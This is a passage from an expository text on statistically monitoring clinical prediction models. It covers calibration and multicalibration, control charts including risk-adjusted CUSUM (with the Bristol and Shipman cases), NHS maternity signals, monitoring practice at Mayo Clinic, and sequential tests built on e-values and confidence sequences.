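The developers could have chosen another outcome to predict with little loss. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data to predict either total cost or the number of active chronic conditions. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the conditions model. But Black patients made up only 14.1% of the cost model's top group, compared with 26.7% of the conditions model's.

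Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but their review did little to help. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. An overseer therefore needs to check a predictor against at least one outcome closer to its purpose than the one it was trained to predict. Here, those outcomes were laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

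### From the average to the curve

Even with the right outcome, a good AUC does not guarantee good calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million people in the UK. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110. An overseer who looked only at the AUC would slightly prefer the model that would lead to overtreatment.

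Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. The least strict, mean calibration, requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate.

The next, weak calibration, also asks whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. A statistician fits the line

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the prediction,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Ideally, a is 0 and b is 1. A slope b below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a at 0 and b at 0.63, for example, patients given a 90% risk would have the event about 80% of the time, and patients given 10% about 20% of the time. Researchers in Innsbruck found a slope of 0.63 when they tested a model for coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients. The model also overestimated risk in general.

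A good intercept and slope can still hide errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. Moderate calibration rules this out. If S is the predicted risk and Y is 1 when the event happens, it requires

P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r for every predicted value r.

An overseer checks this by plotting observed event rates against predicted risks. The curve should follow the diagonal.

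Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without for a precise curve. At the Boston hospitals' sepsis rate, collecting 200 events would take about 6,000 stays, or roughly two weeks. Patients under 34 had only 54 cases in eleven weeks, so reaching 200 in that group would take about nine months.

The strictest level, strong calibration, requires the right event rate for every possible combination of inputs. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian.

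When a model's scores are not probabilities, as with the Epic model, somebody has to decide what risk each score stands for before an overseer can check the model's calibration. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the Epic scores to run from 0 to 1 and found a calibration error of 0.05 for Sepsis-3. Only 2.9% of the stays involved sepsis, so if the error is the usual average gap between predicted and observed rates, a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have had a lower error, about 0.03.

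Calibration gets little attention in work on monitoring. Andersen and colleagues reviewed 39 articles, guidelines and other sources on monitoring clinical AI. Measures such as sensitivity and PPV appeared in 27, the AUC in 11, calibration in 6 and comparisons between groups of patients in 3. Few of the sources explained the choice of measures.

### Calibration within every group

Even a perfect calibration curve can hide errors that cancel out between groups. Suppose a predictor assigns each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of some event, and 300 of them have it. Half of the patients are older, and 200 of the events occur among them, so the true rate is 40% for older patients and 20% for younger ones. The prediction is wrong by ten percentage points for both groups, but the curve shows no error.

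A hospital can look for such errors in groups chosen in advance. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compared the model's calibration by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type. It corrected for the number of comparisons, because with enough groups, a few will look bad by chance.

Fixing each group separately does not work when groups overlap. An older woman at a certain clinic belongs to at least three groups, and each might call for a different correction. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead asks for one predictor that is calibrated within all the groups at once. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures how far a predictor falls short. Let g(X) be 1 if patient X belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. Then the error is

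max over groups g of Σᵥ |E[ g(X) · 1{prediction = v} · (v − Y) ]|.

For each predicted value v, this measure takes the gap between v and the average outcome among the group's members who received that prediction, weighted by their share of all patients. It adds up the absolute gaps for each group and reports the largest total. In the example above, the older patients' total is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, although the error for all patients together is zero. Because of the weighting, a group that makes up 1% of patients cannot have a total above 0.01, however wrong its predictions are.

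Multicalibration also depends on the outcome. The cost algorithm was well calibrated for both Black and white patients, but only for cost.

This stricter standard needs more data. To keep the error below a tolerance ε, plain calibration needs a number of cases that grows like 1/ε², because a predictor can pass by giving everyone the overall event rate. Some collections of groups rule out this shortcut, so the predictor must learn how risk varies in fine detail, and the number of cases grows like 1/ε³. Halving the tolerance then requires about eight times as many cases, compared with four times for plain calibration.

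That result covers collections of groups that can grow as the tolerance shrinks. For a short fixed list of groups, the number of cases needed still grows like 1/ε², but it can be large even at a loose tolerance. For example, ten yes-or-no characteristics can divide patients into 1,024 cells, and the simplest method estimates an event rate in each.

These figures are for building a predictor, but a regulator or hospital usually has to check one that somebody else built. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that checking can take an impractical amount of computation even though the number of cases needed is manageable. That number grows like (d + m)/ε², where m is the number of different values the predictor can give and d measures how varied the groups are. The computation is difficult because predictions within a group may be too high at some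 values and too low at others, and both kinds of error count. A standard search program can find the worst group only after someone has specified the direction of the error at each value, so an auditor would have to run 2ᵐ searches, one for each combination of directions. For a predictor that gives whole percentages from 0 to 100, which has 101 possible values, that is about 2.5 million trillion trillion searches. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method works for every collection of groups, even if the auditor accepts a close approximation.

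The auditor can avoid this by looking for the worst group separately at each predicted value, which takes only two searches per value, or 202 in this example. A predictor that passes this test, called swap multicalibration, also passes the ordinary one. But the test needs more data, because Okoroafor's method requires a number of cases that grows with m × d instead of m + d.

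## How does a control chart tell a failing predictor from chance?

Suppose a predictor assigns a 10% risk of sepsis to each of 400 patients every month. If 10% is right, an average of 40 a month will develop it, but the count might be 35 one month and 47 the next by chance. A count of 60 would be hard to explain by chance. To distinguish between such months, the overseer plots a running statistic on a control chart and looks for a cause only when the statistic crosses a limit.

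### Common and special causes

The American engineer Walter Shewhart invented the control chart for factories in the 1920s. He divided the causes of variation into two kinds. Common causes are the many small influences always at work in a stable process, and they make the monthly count vary around 40. A special cause is something new, such as a change in a laboratory's blood test. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, an article in *The Lancet*, argues that telling the two apart guides people to the right action. A hospital that investigates every month with 47 cases will search for special causes that don't exist, and may try to fix a predictor that already works. The hospital needs to find out what changed when there is a special cause, but to reduce the ordinary variation it needs a better predictor.

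*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction between common and special causes to a hypothetical AI system that forecasts patients' blood pressure. The manufacturer might specify that 95% of forecasts will fall within 5 mmHg of the measured value. Errors that match this specification have common causes, because blood pressure is never fully predictable. If the hospital then adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the guidelines change how a patient's medication relates to their later blood pressure. The forecasts may get worse as a result, and the change in guidelines would be a special cause.

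### Three charts

Shewhart's own chart plots each result separately. If μ is the expected value and σ the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation), the usual limits are

μ ± 3σ.

For the 400 patients, μ is 40 and σ is √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6, so the limits are 22 and 58.

A chart's average run length is the average number of points before it raises an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed, because every alarm is then false, and short after a real change. Widening the limits lengthens it in both cases.

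The weakness of Shewhart's chart is that it has no memory. Five months in a row with 50 cases would make most people suspicious, but each count is inside the limits. The other two charts carry information forward from month to month. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) mixes each new result xₙ with the previous average:

zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁, starting from z₀ = μ.

With λ = 0.2, the latest month counts for 20% of the average, the month before for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. Averaging reduces chance variation, so the limits can be tighter. They settle at μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where L sets the false alarm rate. With L = 2.938, the limits in the example settle at about 34 and 46 cases.

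The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up deviations from the expected value, after subtracting an allowance k each time:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − μ)/σ − k).

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Overseers usually set k to half the shift, in standard deviations, that they want to detect quickly. With k = 0.5, only months with more than 43 cases raise the sum. A second sum of the same kind detects falls.

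*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives average run lengths for all three charts. The CUSUM here has k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA has the settings above.

| Size of shift | In the example | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 cases a month | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 43 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1σ | 46 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2σ | 52 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
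| 3σ | 58 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

If the sepsis rate rises just enough to bring six extra cases a month, Shewhart's chart takes almost four years on average to detect the change, while the other two take ten months and also raise fewer false alarms. Shewhart's chart is quicker only for very large shifts, so some overseers run it alongside a CUSUM.

All three formulas assume that μ and σ are known, and a poor baseline can make a good chart misleading. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from England, where the government told hospitals to cut infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. One hospital trust had 37 cases in 2002–03 and 23 the next year, and the government based its targets on the 23. The trust then had 40, 41 and 38 cases and missed its targets three years running, although it was doing about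 as well as before its lucky year. Several years of data would have given a fairer baseline. But constantly updating the baseline hides a slow decline by making it part of the baseline.

### Scoring each case against its own risk

Patients do not all have a 10% risk. If a hospital starts to admit sicker people, more will develop sepsis, and a chart with a fixed μ will raise an alarm even if the predictor gave each patient the right risk. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) solved this problem for surgeons in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. Their method suits predictors well because it uses a separate predicted risk p for every case.

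The chart compares the hypothesis that the predicted risks are right with the hypothesis that the odds of the event are double what the predictions imply. A predicted risk of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and doubling those odds raises the risk to 2p/(1 + p). A 10% risk, for example, becomes about 18%.

Each outcome is evidence for one hypothesis or the other, and its strength is the ratio of the chances that the two hypotheses give that outcome. For an event, the ratio is

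[2p/(1 + p)] ÷ p = 2/(1 + p).

For a case without the event, it is

[(1 − p)/(1 + p)] ÷ (1 − p) = 1/(1 + p).

Taking natural logarithms turns these ratios into scores that can be added up. An event scores W = log(2/(1 + p)), which is positive, and a non-event scores W = log(1/(1 + p)), which is negative. After each case t, the running sum is

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ).

The sum never falls below zero. Otherwise, a long run of good results would build up a credit that later failures would have to use up before anyone noticed them. Here are seven invented cases:

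| Case | Predicted risk | Outcome | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | no event | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | event | +0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 20% | no event | −0.18 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 40% | event | +0.36 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2% | no event | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 50% | no event | −0.41 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 10% | event | +0.60 | 0.99 |

An event in a patient whose predicted risk was 5% raises the sum almost twice as much as an event in a patient at 40%. No single case adds close to 4.5, the limit Steiner and colleagues used in their example, so the chart never treats one prediction as a mistake.

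If the true odds of an event are double the predicted odds, the time to an alarm depends mostly on how long it takes to collect some 25 events. Suppose every patient has a predicted risk of 10%. An event adds 0.598 to the sum and a non-event subtracts 0.095. With the odds doubled, events happen in 18.2% of cases, so the sum rises by an average of 0.182 × 0.598 − 0.818 × 0.095 = 0.031 per case. Dividing the alarm threshold of 4.5 by 0.031 gives roughly 150 cases, about 27 of them with the event. At a predicted risk of 1%, the average rise is only 0.0038, so the alarm takes roughly 1,200 cases, but these include about 24 events. Non-events carry little information at low risks because they are expected.

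This division ignores resets to zero, which shorten the wait, and overshoot, which lengthens it because the last event usually carries the sum somewhat past the limit. The resets matter more, so a standard approximation that allows for both gives averages about a fifth lower.

A chart takes longer to detect smaller errors. In the earlier sepsis example, the predictor gives patients a 12% risk, but 18% of them develop sepsis, so the actual odds are about 1.6 times the predicted odds. By the same approximation, a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds would need around 200 such patients to find this error, which a large hospital might collect in weeks.

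Steiner and colleagues calculated the run lengths for a British heart surgery centre that performed 6,994 operations between 1992 and 1998. They used data from the first two years to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 30 days, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%. With the limit at 4.5, a false alarm would occur on average once in 9,600 patients, or about every nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after an average of 215 patients, or about eleven weeks. A CUSUM that added up observed minus expected deaths, with the same false alarm rate, would take an average of 485 patients. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, also found in simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM does better than the variable life-adjusted display, a popular plot of expected against observed deaths.

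The centre's records also showed why adjusting for risk matters. The trainee surgeons had easy cases, and senior surgeons took over when an operation went badly. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, compared with 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing unusually well. An unadjusted chart for one experienced surgeon raised an alarm in late 1994 because that surgeon operated on sicker patients. Both signals disappeared when the researchers adjusted for risk.

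In surgery, the overseer assumes that the predicted risk, p, is accurate and checks the surgeon's results against it. To monitor an AI system, the overseer uses the predictor's own outputs as p and checks whether they are accurate. The calculation is the same in both cases, so an alarm shows only that more events have occurred than predicted. The predictor may have started to underestimate risk, or the patients' care may have got worse. To catch a predictor that overestimates risk, the overseer needs a second chart designed to detect a halving of the odds.

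### Bristol and Shipman

Two English scandals led statisticians to ask how early a control chart could have detected the excess deaths. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many children died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients for more than two decades until his arrest in 1998. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and judged another 45 probable.

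*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) re-examined the Bristol and Shipman records. Its test accumulates the same kind of evidence as Steiner's chart but does not reset at zero. For Bristol, using operations on babies under one year old from 1984 to 1995, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart operations came out. For Shipman, using deaths among patients aged 65 and over, the alarm could have come in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the source of the data and on whose death rate his was compared with.

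The same method gave dates twelve years apart, which shows how much the result depends on the expected rate. Retellings tend to keep the earlier date. Stuart Ritchie, reviewing a later book by Spiegelhalter in *The Spectator*, reports the conclusion that the model would have stopped Shipman by 1984 and saved 175 lives. That assumes somebody had the data, watched the chart and acted at once. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) are more careful in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, where they call Shipman "theoretically detectable" at the end of 1985 and point out that nobody had figures on family doctors' death rates.

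The size of the excess also affected how quickly a chart could detect it. Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman?* reports that Shipman had about ten more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s, an excess of 1.7 standard deviations, and nearly 40 more in 1998, an excess of 6.6 standard deviations. A Shewhart chart with one point a year would take about ten years on average to detect the smaller excess. It would almost certainly detect the larger one immediately, but by then Shipman had killed most of his victims.

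A control chart that flags a murderer is useful only if it does not also flag hundreds of innocent doctors. A team at Imperial College London tested this for the Shipman inquiry on the records of 1,009 family doctors. Death rates among the doctors' patients varied more than 30-fold even after adjustment for age, so the team widened the expected variation to allow for unmeasured differences between patients. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, twelve doctors crossed the limit between 1993 and 1999, including Shipman, the murderer. The other eleven had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their death rates.

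Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, report a different count from the same project, with 33 doctors over the limit, again including Shipman. They put detection at 97% and false alarms at 5%, and attribute most of the extra alarms to poor data and to patients in nursing homes or hospices. On either count, most alarms had an innocent explanation, and the chart could not show which one did not. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into baby deaths at an English hospital, Shipman's signal alone would not have shown that he was a murderer, but it would have become a real concern when investigators could not explain it as they had explained the others.

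England now uses such charts routinely in maternity care. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced the national rollout of a CUSUM chart for each maternity unit. Each chart counts stillbirths at full term and deaths of full-term babies within 28 days of birth, and is designed to detect a doubling of the expected number. An amber signal supposedly means 95% confidence that the increase is real, and a red signal means 99%.

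Those percentages are misleading. NHS England's *Methodology and data sources* shows that they come from average run lengths of 20 and 100. The chart plots one point a month, so a unit where nothing is wrong would reach the amber limit after 20 months on average and the red limit after a little over eight years. Neither figure gives the probability that an alarm is real, because that also depends on how many units have deteriorated. If none has, every alarm is false. An overseer who adopts these charts for AI should read a run length as the average time to a false alarm, and expect false alarms separately for every predictor and every hospital.

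### From surgeons to algorithms

Feng and colleagues want hospitals to set up units that do for algorithms what quality improvement teams already do for surgery and nursing. They call them AI-QI units. Because no clinical department has all the necessary skills, a unit would span departments and bring together doctors, statisticians, computing staff and the model's developers. It would run charts on three things:

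- **Outcomes.** A chart of the sepsis rate shows whether the illness has become more common.
- **Inputs.** Charts of age, heart rate or missing values show whether different patients or different data are reaching the model. They need no outcomes.
- **The relation between inputs and outcomes.** A chart of the model's errors shows whether similar patients now fare differently.

A chart of overall performance is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. The AUC can fall because the patients have changed or because the illness has, and only the second means that something the model learned is no longer true. Feng and colleagues recommend tests that separate the two. For each of many possible past dates of a change, these tests refit the model to the cases since then and measure how far the new version differs from the old one. Each point on an AUC chart also requires a batch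 of cases, so the chart can't be updated after every case, as a CUSUM of scores can.

In a simulation of the blood pressure system, Feng and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and outcomes at the 30th patient, and the chart raised an alarm at the 35th. It needed far fewer than the 150 cases calculated above, partly because the simulated change was large. A blood pressure reading also shows how far off a forecast was, while a yes-or-no outcome gives far less information. Most AI risk scores predict yes-or-no outcomes, so a chart monitoring one should be expected to need many more than five patients to detect a change. Feng and colleagues add that very few studies have tested continuous monitoring on real medical data.

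In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, charted the inputs to radiology models, using real images but simulated drift. A model trained on chest X-rays will produce a confident answer even for an image of a knee. Simple statistics such as average brightness could not separate the two kinds of image, so the researchers trained a neural network to reduce each image to a list of numbers. They then measured how far that list was from the average for proper chest X-rays and plotted the distance on the control chart.

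The method separated chest X-rays from other images with 99.5% accuracy, and cross-sectional CT scans from CT scans in other planes with 91.3%. The researchers then simulated a hospital with 100 X-rays a day and raised the share of wrong images from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The monitor detected the change within two days, after about six to ten wrong images. Shewhart's limits worked best for catching single odd images, and the CUSUM for small, persistent drift, as expected from the run lengths for factory measurements. But these charts can detect only images that don't belong. The distance will not change if the X-rays look normal but the model has started to make errors on them.

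### Two checks a week at Mayo Clinic

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine monitoring of Control Tower, a model that two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota have used since 2018 to predict which patients need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and ran about 80,000 times a day. Four members of the data science team took month-long turns checking it every Monday and Thursday. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The model's builder did not take a turn, because their job was to retrain it when necessary.

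The team compared the past two weeks of predictions with those from the training data. They did the same for every input, and could sort the inputs by their importance to the model. Other screens showed missing values and the number of predictions per day, since a day with none usually meant something had broken.

The team monitored the predicted probabilities but did not compare them with outcomes. They had meant to collect data on which patients actually received palliative care, but other work kept them from doing so, so they could not tell whether patients given a 20% probability still received it about 20% of the time.

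Most of the faults the team logged were technical. Databases became unavailable overnight, a server's security certificate needed updating, and a change to a table of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries. A subtler fault made the number of troponin tests, which detect heart damage, appear to fall gradually. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model did not recognise. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input.

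Input charts catch this kind of fault well. A reviewer of single scores might miss it, because a patient with no recorded troponin test looks like a patient who did not need one. A slow change in the predictions was harder to interpret. Over two years, the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues consider too small to matter in practice. If they mean percentage points, the total rise is about 3.7 points, which is a lot for a model that gives most patients a risk near zero. The patients may have become sicker, or the model may have drifted, and only outcome data could show which.

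The team also had trouble agreeing on what counted as an alarm. One member might dismiss a 5% shift in an input that another would want to act on at once, so they discussed shifts by email. Faust and colleagues suggest using control charts to set in advance how much drift to tolerate. The platform marked inputs red when a statistical test found significant drift, but at the 5% level used, about six of 126 stable inputs would turn red by chance. Some real shifts also occur in inputs that barely affect the predictions.

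### After the alarm

An alarm starts an investigation, and the most drastic remedy is rarely the right one. Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent assessor with clinical knowledge examine the deaths that triggered the alarm. The patients may have had risk factors that the model left out, or someone other than the surgeon may be at fault, such as staff who gave poor care after the operation. For AI systems, Feng and colleagues suggest a fishbone diagram, an old quality-control tool. The drop in performance is the fish's head, and the possible causes branch off the spine in groups, such as new equipment, different patients or a change in treatment. Doctors who act on a warning may also prevent the event it predicted, which makes a good predictor look worse. The chart then has to correct for treatment.

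Mayo's team looks for faults in the data supply before it considers retraining. In the troponin case, for example, a model retrained on data with the missing code would have learned to treat absent troponin results as information about patients, even though the laboratory's software was the reason they were absent. Faust and colleagues mention this danger as one reason not to let a model retrain automatically.

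If the data are sound and the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed permanently, the hospital can alter the model. The mildest change is recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities without changing the ranking of patients, for example by fitting a new intercept and slope to the log-odds. A revision also accounts for other variables that have shifted. The most thorough option is to retrain the model from scratch.

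More thorough changes to a model require more data. An alarm after 25 events comes long before the 200 events suggested for a precise calibration curve, so the hospital will know that something is wrong before it knows exactly what. A model retrained on so few cases would mostly learn noise. Feng and colleagues note that medical data accumulate slowly and that simple updates are often highly effective. Retraining only on recent cases also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new data overwrite what the model learned before, while retraining on all past cases may make it adapt too slowly.

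Meanwhile, Mayo's team used a four-colour system to tell doctors whether to rely on the scores. Blue meant the tool was working normally, and green meant its layout had changed slightly. Yellow meant the tool might be performing worse, for instance because the scores were a day old, and doctors could decide whether to use them. Red meant doctors should not use the tool until the team had fixed it, for instance because an important input was missing altogether. Computing staff usually fixed technical faults the same day, but repairs took up to a week when the hospital put some of these staff on leave during the COVID-19 pandemic.

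At Mayo, the team that built the model also monitored it. When a hospital buys a model, someone has to decide who will monitor and update it. The manufacturer can pool data from many hospitals but would be judging its own product, while the hospital can choose the measures that matter locally but sees only its own patients. Feng and colleagues expect the two to share the updating, with hospitals making local adjustments and manufacturers handling larger changes. They want an independent body to do the monitoring, and a regulator that can suspend a model's licence if its performance drops at several sites.

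England's maternity system is much more specific about who must act. After every signal, NHS England requires a unit's senior doctors and midwives to complete a safety check with labour ward staff. Within eight working days, an executive on the hospital trust's board must approve the check, and the unit must share it with regional officials even if it found nothing. After a red signal, someone from outside the trust must review the check first. Each unit also practises the check at least once a year. A red signal resets the sum to zero so that the chart can respond to a new increase, but NHS England's *MOSS chart interpretation guide* warns that the reset does not mean the problem is solved.

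## How can a predictor be watched continuously without too many false alarms?

A hospital that learns its patients' outcomes every week will want to check its predictor every week. Control charts allow this, but they all raise a false alarm eventually, and the overseer can only set the average time until the first one. Ordinary statistical tests are less suitable because their error rates hold only if the data are checked once. Newer methods let an overseer check the predictor after every patient's outcome, for as long as it is in use, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a limit such as 5%.

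### Fifty looks at a 5% test

Suppose nothing is wrong with a predictor, and a hospital tests it after every batch of patients, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If each test uses only the newest batch, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If each test pools all the patients so far, that chance grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. The pooled figures below are for a two-sided test on equal batches.

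| Looks | Chance of a false alarm, newest batch only | Chance of a false alarm, all data pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |

Pooling only delays the problem, because the chance of a false alarm still climbs towards 100% if the hospital keeps checking. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) traces this to the definition of a p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if nothing were wrong. A p-value is valid only if the analyst fixed the number of cases beforehand.

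Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used a simulation to show that repeated checking raises the chance of an error. They generated streams of yes-or-no results with a true rate of 60% and computed a standard lower bound on the rate, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they checked each stream once. When they kept checking as the data came in, the share of streams in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

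An overseer can limit false alarms by dividing the 5% allowance among the looks, but continuous watching means dividing it among infinitely many. One scheme assigns half of the 5% to the first look, a quarter to the second and so on, so the twentieth look is allowed a false-alarm chance of only about one in 20 million. If the shares instead shrink with the square of the look's number, the twentieth is allowed about one in 13,000. Under either scheme, later looks need very strong evidence to raise an alarm. Dividing the allowance this way is also stricter than necessary, because it ignores the data that successive looks share.

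### Wald's test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares two exact hypotheses and lets an overseer check the results after every case. In the earlier example, a predictor gives patients a 12% risk of sepsis. Suppose the overseer fears that the true figure is 18%. A case of sepsis is 18/12 = 1.5 times as likely at 18% as at 12%, and the absence of sepsis is 82/88 ≈ 0.93 times as likely. The overseer starts with a score of 1 and, after each patient, multiplies it by the number for that patient's outcome.

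Wald's test stops when the product leaves a band. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of missing a real problem, the limits are approximately

(1 − β)/α at the top and β/(1 − α) at the bottom.

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the overseer concludes that the risk is 18% if the product reaches 18, and that it is 12% if the product falls to 0.105. Spiegelhalter and colleagues used a test of this kind on the Bristol and Shipman records. An overseer who plans to keep watching can drop the lower limit and set the upper limit at 1/α, or 20, which keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

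If the true risk is 18%, the logarithm of the product rises by an average of

0.18 × log(18/12) + 0.82 × log(82/88) = 0.015

per patient. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the alarm takes about 200 patients. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can separate two hypotheses. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses the same rule for a drifting classifier that yields 0.05 per case, where a 1% false alarm limit gives a delay of log(100)/0.05, or about 92 cases. Strictness is fairly cheap by this rule. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% in the sepsis example raises the delay from about 200 patients to about 300.

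The weakness of Wald's test is that the overseer has to specify both hypotheses completely. This is easy for a single yes-or-no outcome with a stated risk, but much harder for a measure such as the Brier score, whose distribution nobody knows in advance.

### Betting that something is wrong

If the 12% is right, the average multiplier in Wald's test is 0.12 × 1.5 + 0.88 × 0.932, which is 1 apart from rounding. The product then behaves like the wealth of someone who makes fair bets. This suggests a more general test, in which an imaginary bettor starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that all is well. The overseer sets the odds so that the bettor cannot expect to gain if the hypothesis is true. If the bettor grows rich, the hypothesis is probably false.

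Statisticians call the multiplier from one round an *e-value*. As *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines it, an e-value is never negative and, given everything that has happened so far, averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The running product of e-values is the bettor's wealth, Mₜ. If the average is exactly 1, the wealth is a test martingale. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

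P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

Suppose many bettors each start with £1 and stop as soon as they have £20. The game gives them no advantage, so they end with at most £1 each on average. No more than 5% of them can reach £20, because if more did, their money alone would bring the average above £1.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply this to any loss z between 0 and 1 that should average no more than a limit ε:

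Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)).

Here λ is the size of the bet. Suppose a hospital accepts that its predictor will miss up to 20% of septic patients. Each septic patient is one round, with a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. With λ = 1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and a catch multiplies it by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Here are eight invented patients:

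| Septic patient | Result | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | caught | 0.8 | £0.80 |
| 2 | missed | 1.8 | £1.44 |
| 3 | missed | 1.8 | £2.59 |
| 4 | missed | 1.8 | £4.67 |
| 5 | caught | 0.8 | £3.73 |
| 6 | missed | 1.8 | £6.72 |
| 7 | missed | 1.8 | £12.09 |
| 8 | missed | 1.8 | £21.77 |

The wealth passes £20 at the eighth patient, so the hospital raises an alarm. This predictor failed badly. A predictor that missed 40% of septic patients would take about 30 of them on average to trigger the alarm.

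The size of the bet, λ, affects how long a failure takes to detect but not the guarantee on false alarms. With λ = 0.1, the same 40% miss rate would take about 160 septic patients to detect. With λ = 5, the bettor would lose everything the first time the predictor caught a septic patient. The bettor may change λ from round to round, provided each choice depends only on past rounds. An overseer who does not know how large a failure to expect can divide the £1 among several bettors with different values of λ and watch their total. The guarantee still holds because an average of e-values is itself an e-value, even when the bets depend on one another.

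### Intervals that hold at every look

The same bets can produce a running estimate. The overseer imagines a separate bettor against each possible miss rate and keeps the rates whose bettors have not yet reached £20. These rates form an interval that shrinks as data come in. The series of intervals is called a *confidence sequence*, and there is a 95% probability that every interval in it contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives that assurance only if the overseer checks the data once, at a time chosen in advance.

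An interval that stays valid under continuous checking is wider than an ordinary one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a formula for such an interval around the average of normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 measurements, the margin is about 0.13 on either side, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary interval. In the simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a lower bound built from bets stayed within its 10% error limit however often they checked it, and it was tighter than the standard bound with the allowed error divided among the checks.

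### Harmful and harmless shifts

An alarm that the data have changed may not be worth acting on. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a classifier that separates two groups of cases almost perfectly. If the share of one group falls from 70% to 30%, the data have shifted, but the classifier makes hardly any more mistakes, so retraining it would waste money. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the average loss has risen by more than a tolerance the user chooses.

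Their procedure needs a loss with a fixed maximum, such as a count of mistakes or the Brier score. It then works as follows:

1. Before deployment, measure the loss on a set of cases with known outcomes, and compute an upper bound U on the true original loss.
2. After each new outcome, or each batch of outcomes, update a lower bound Lₜ on the current loss, using a confidence sequence.
3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ > U + tolerance.

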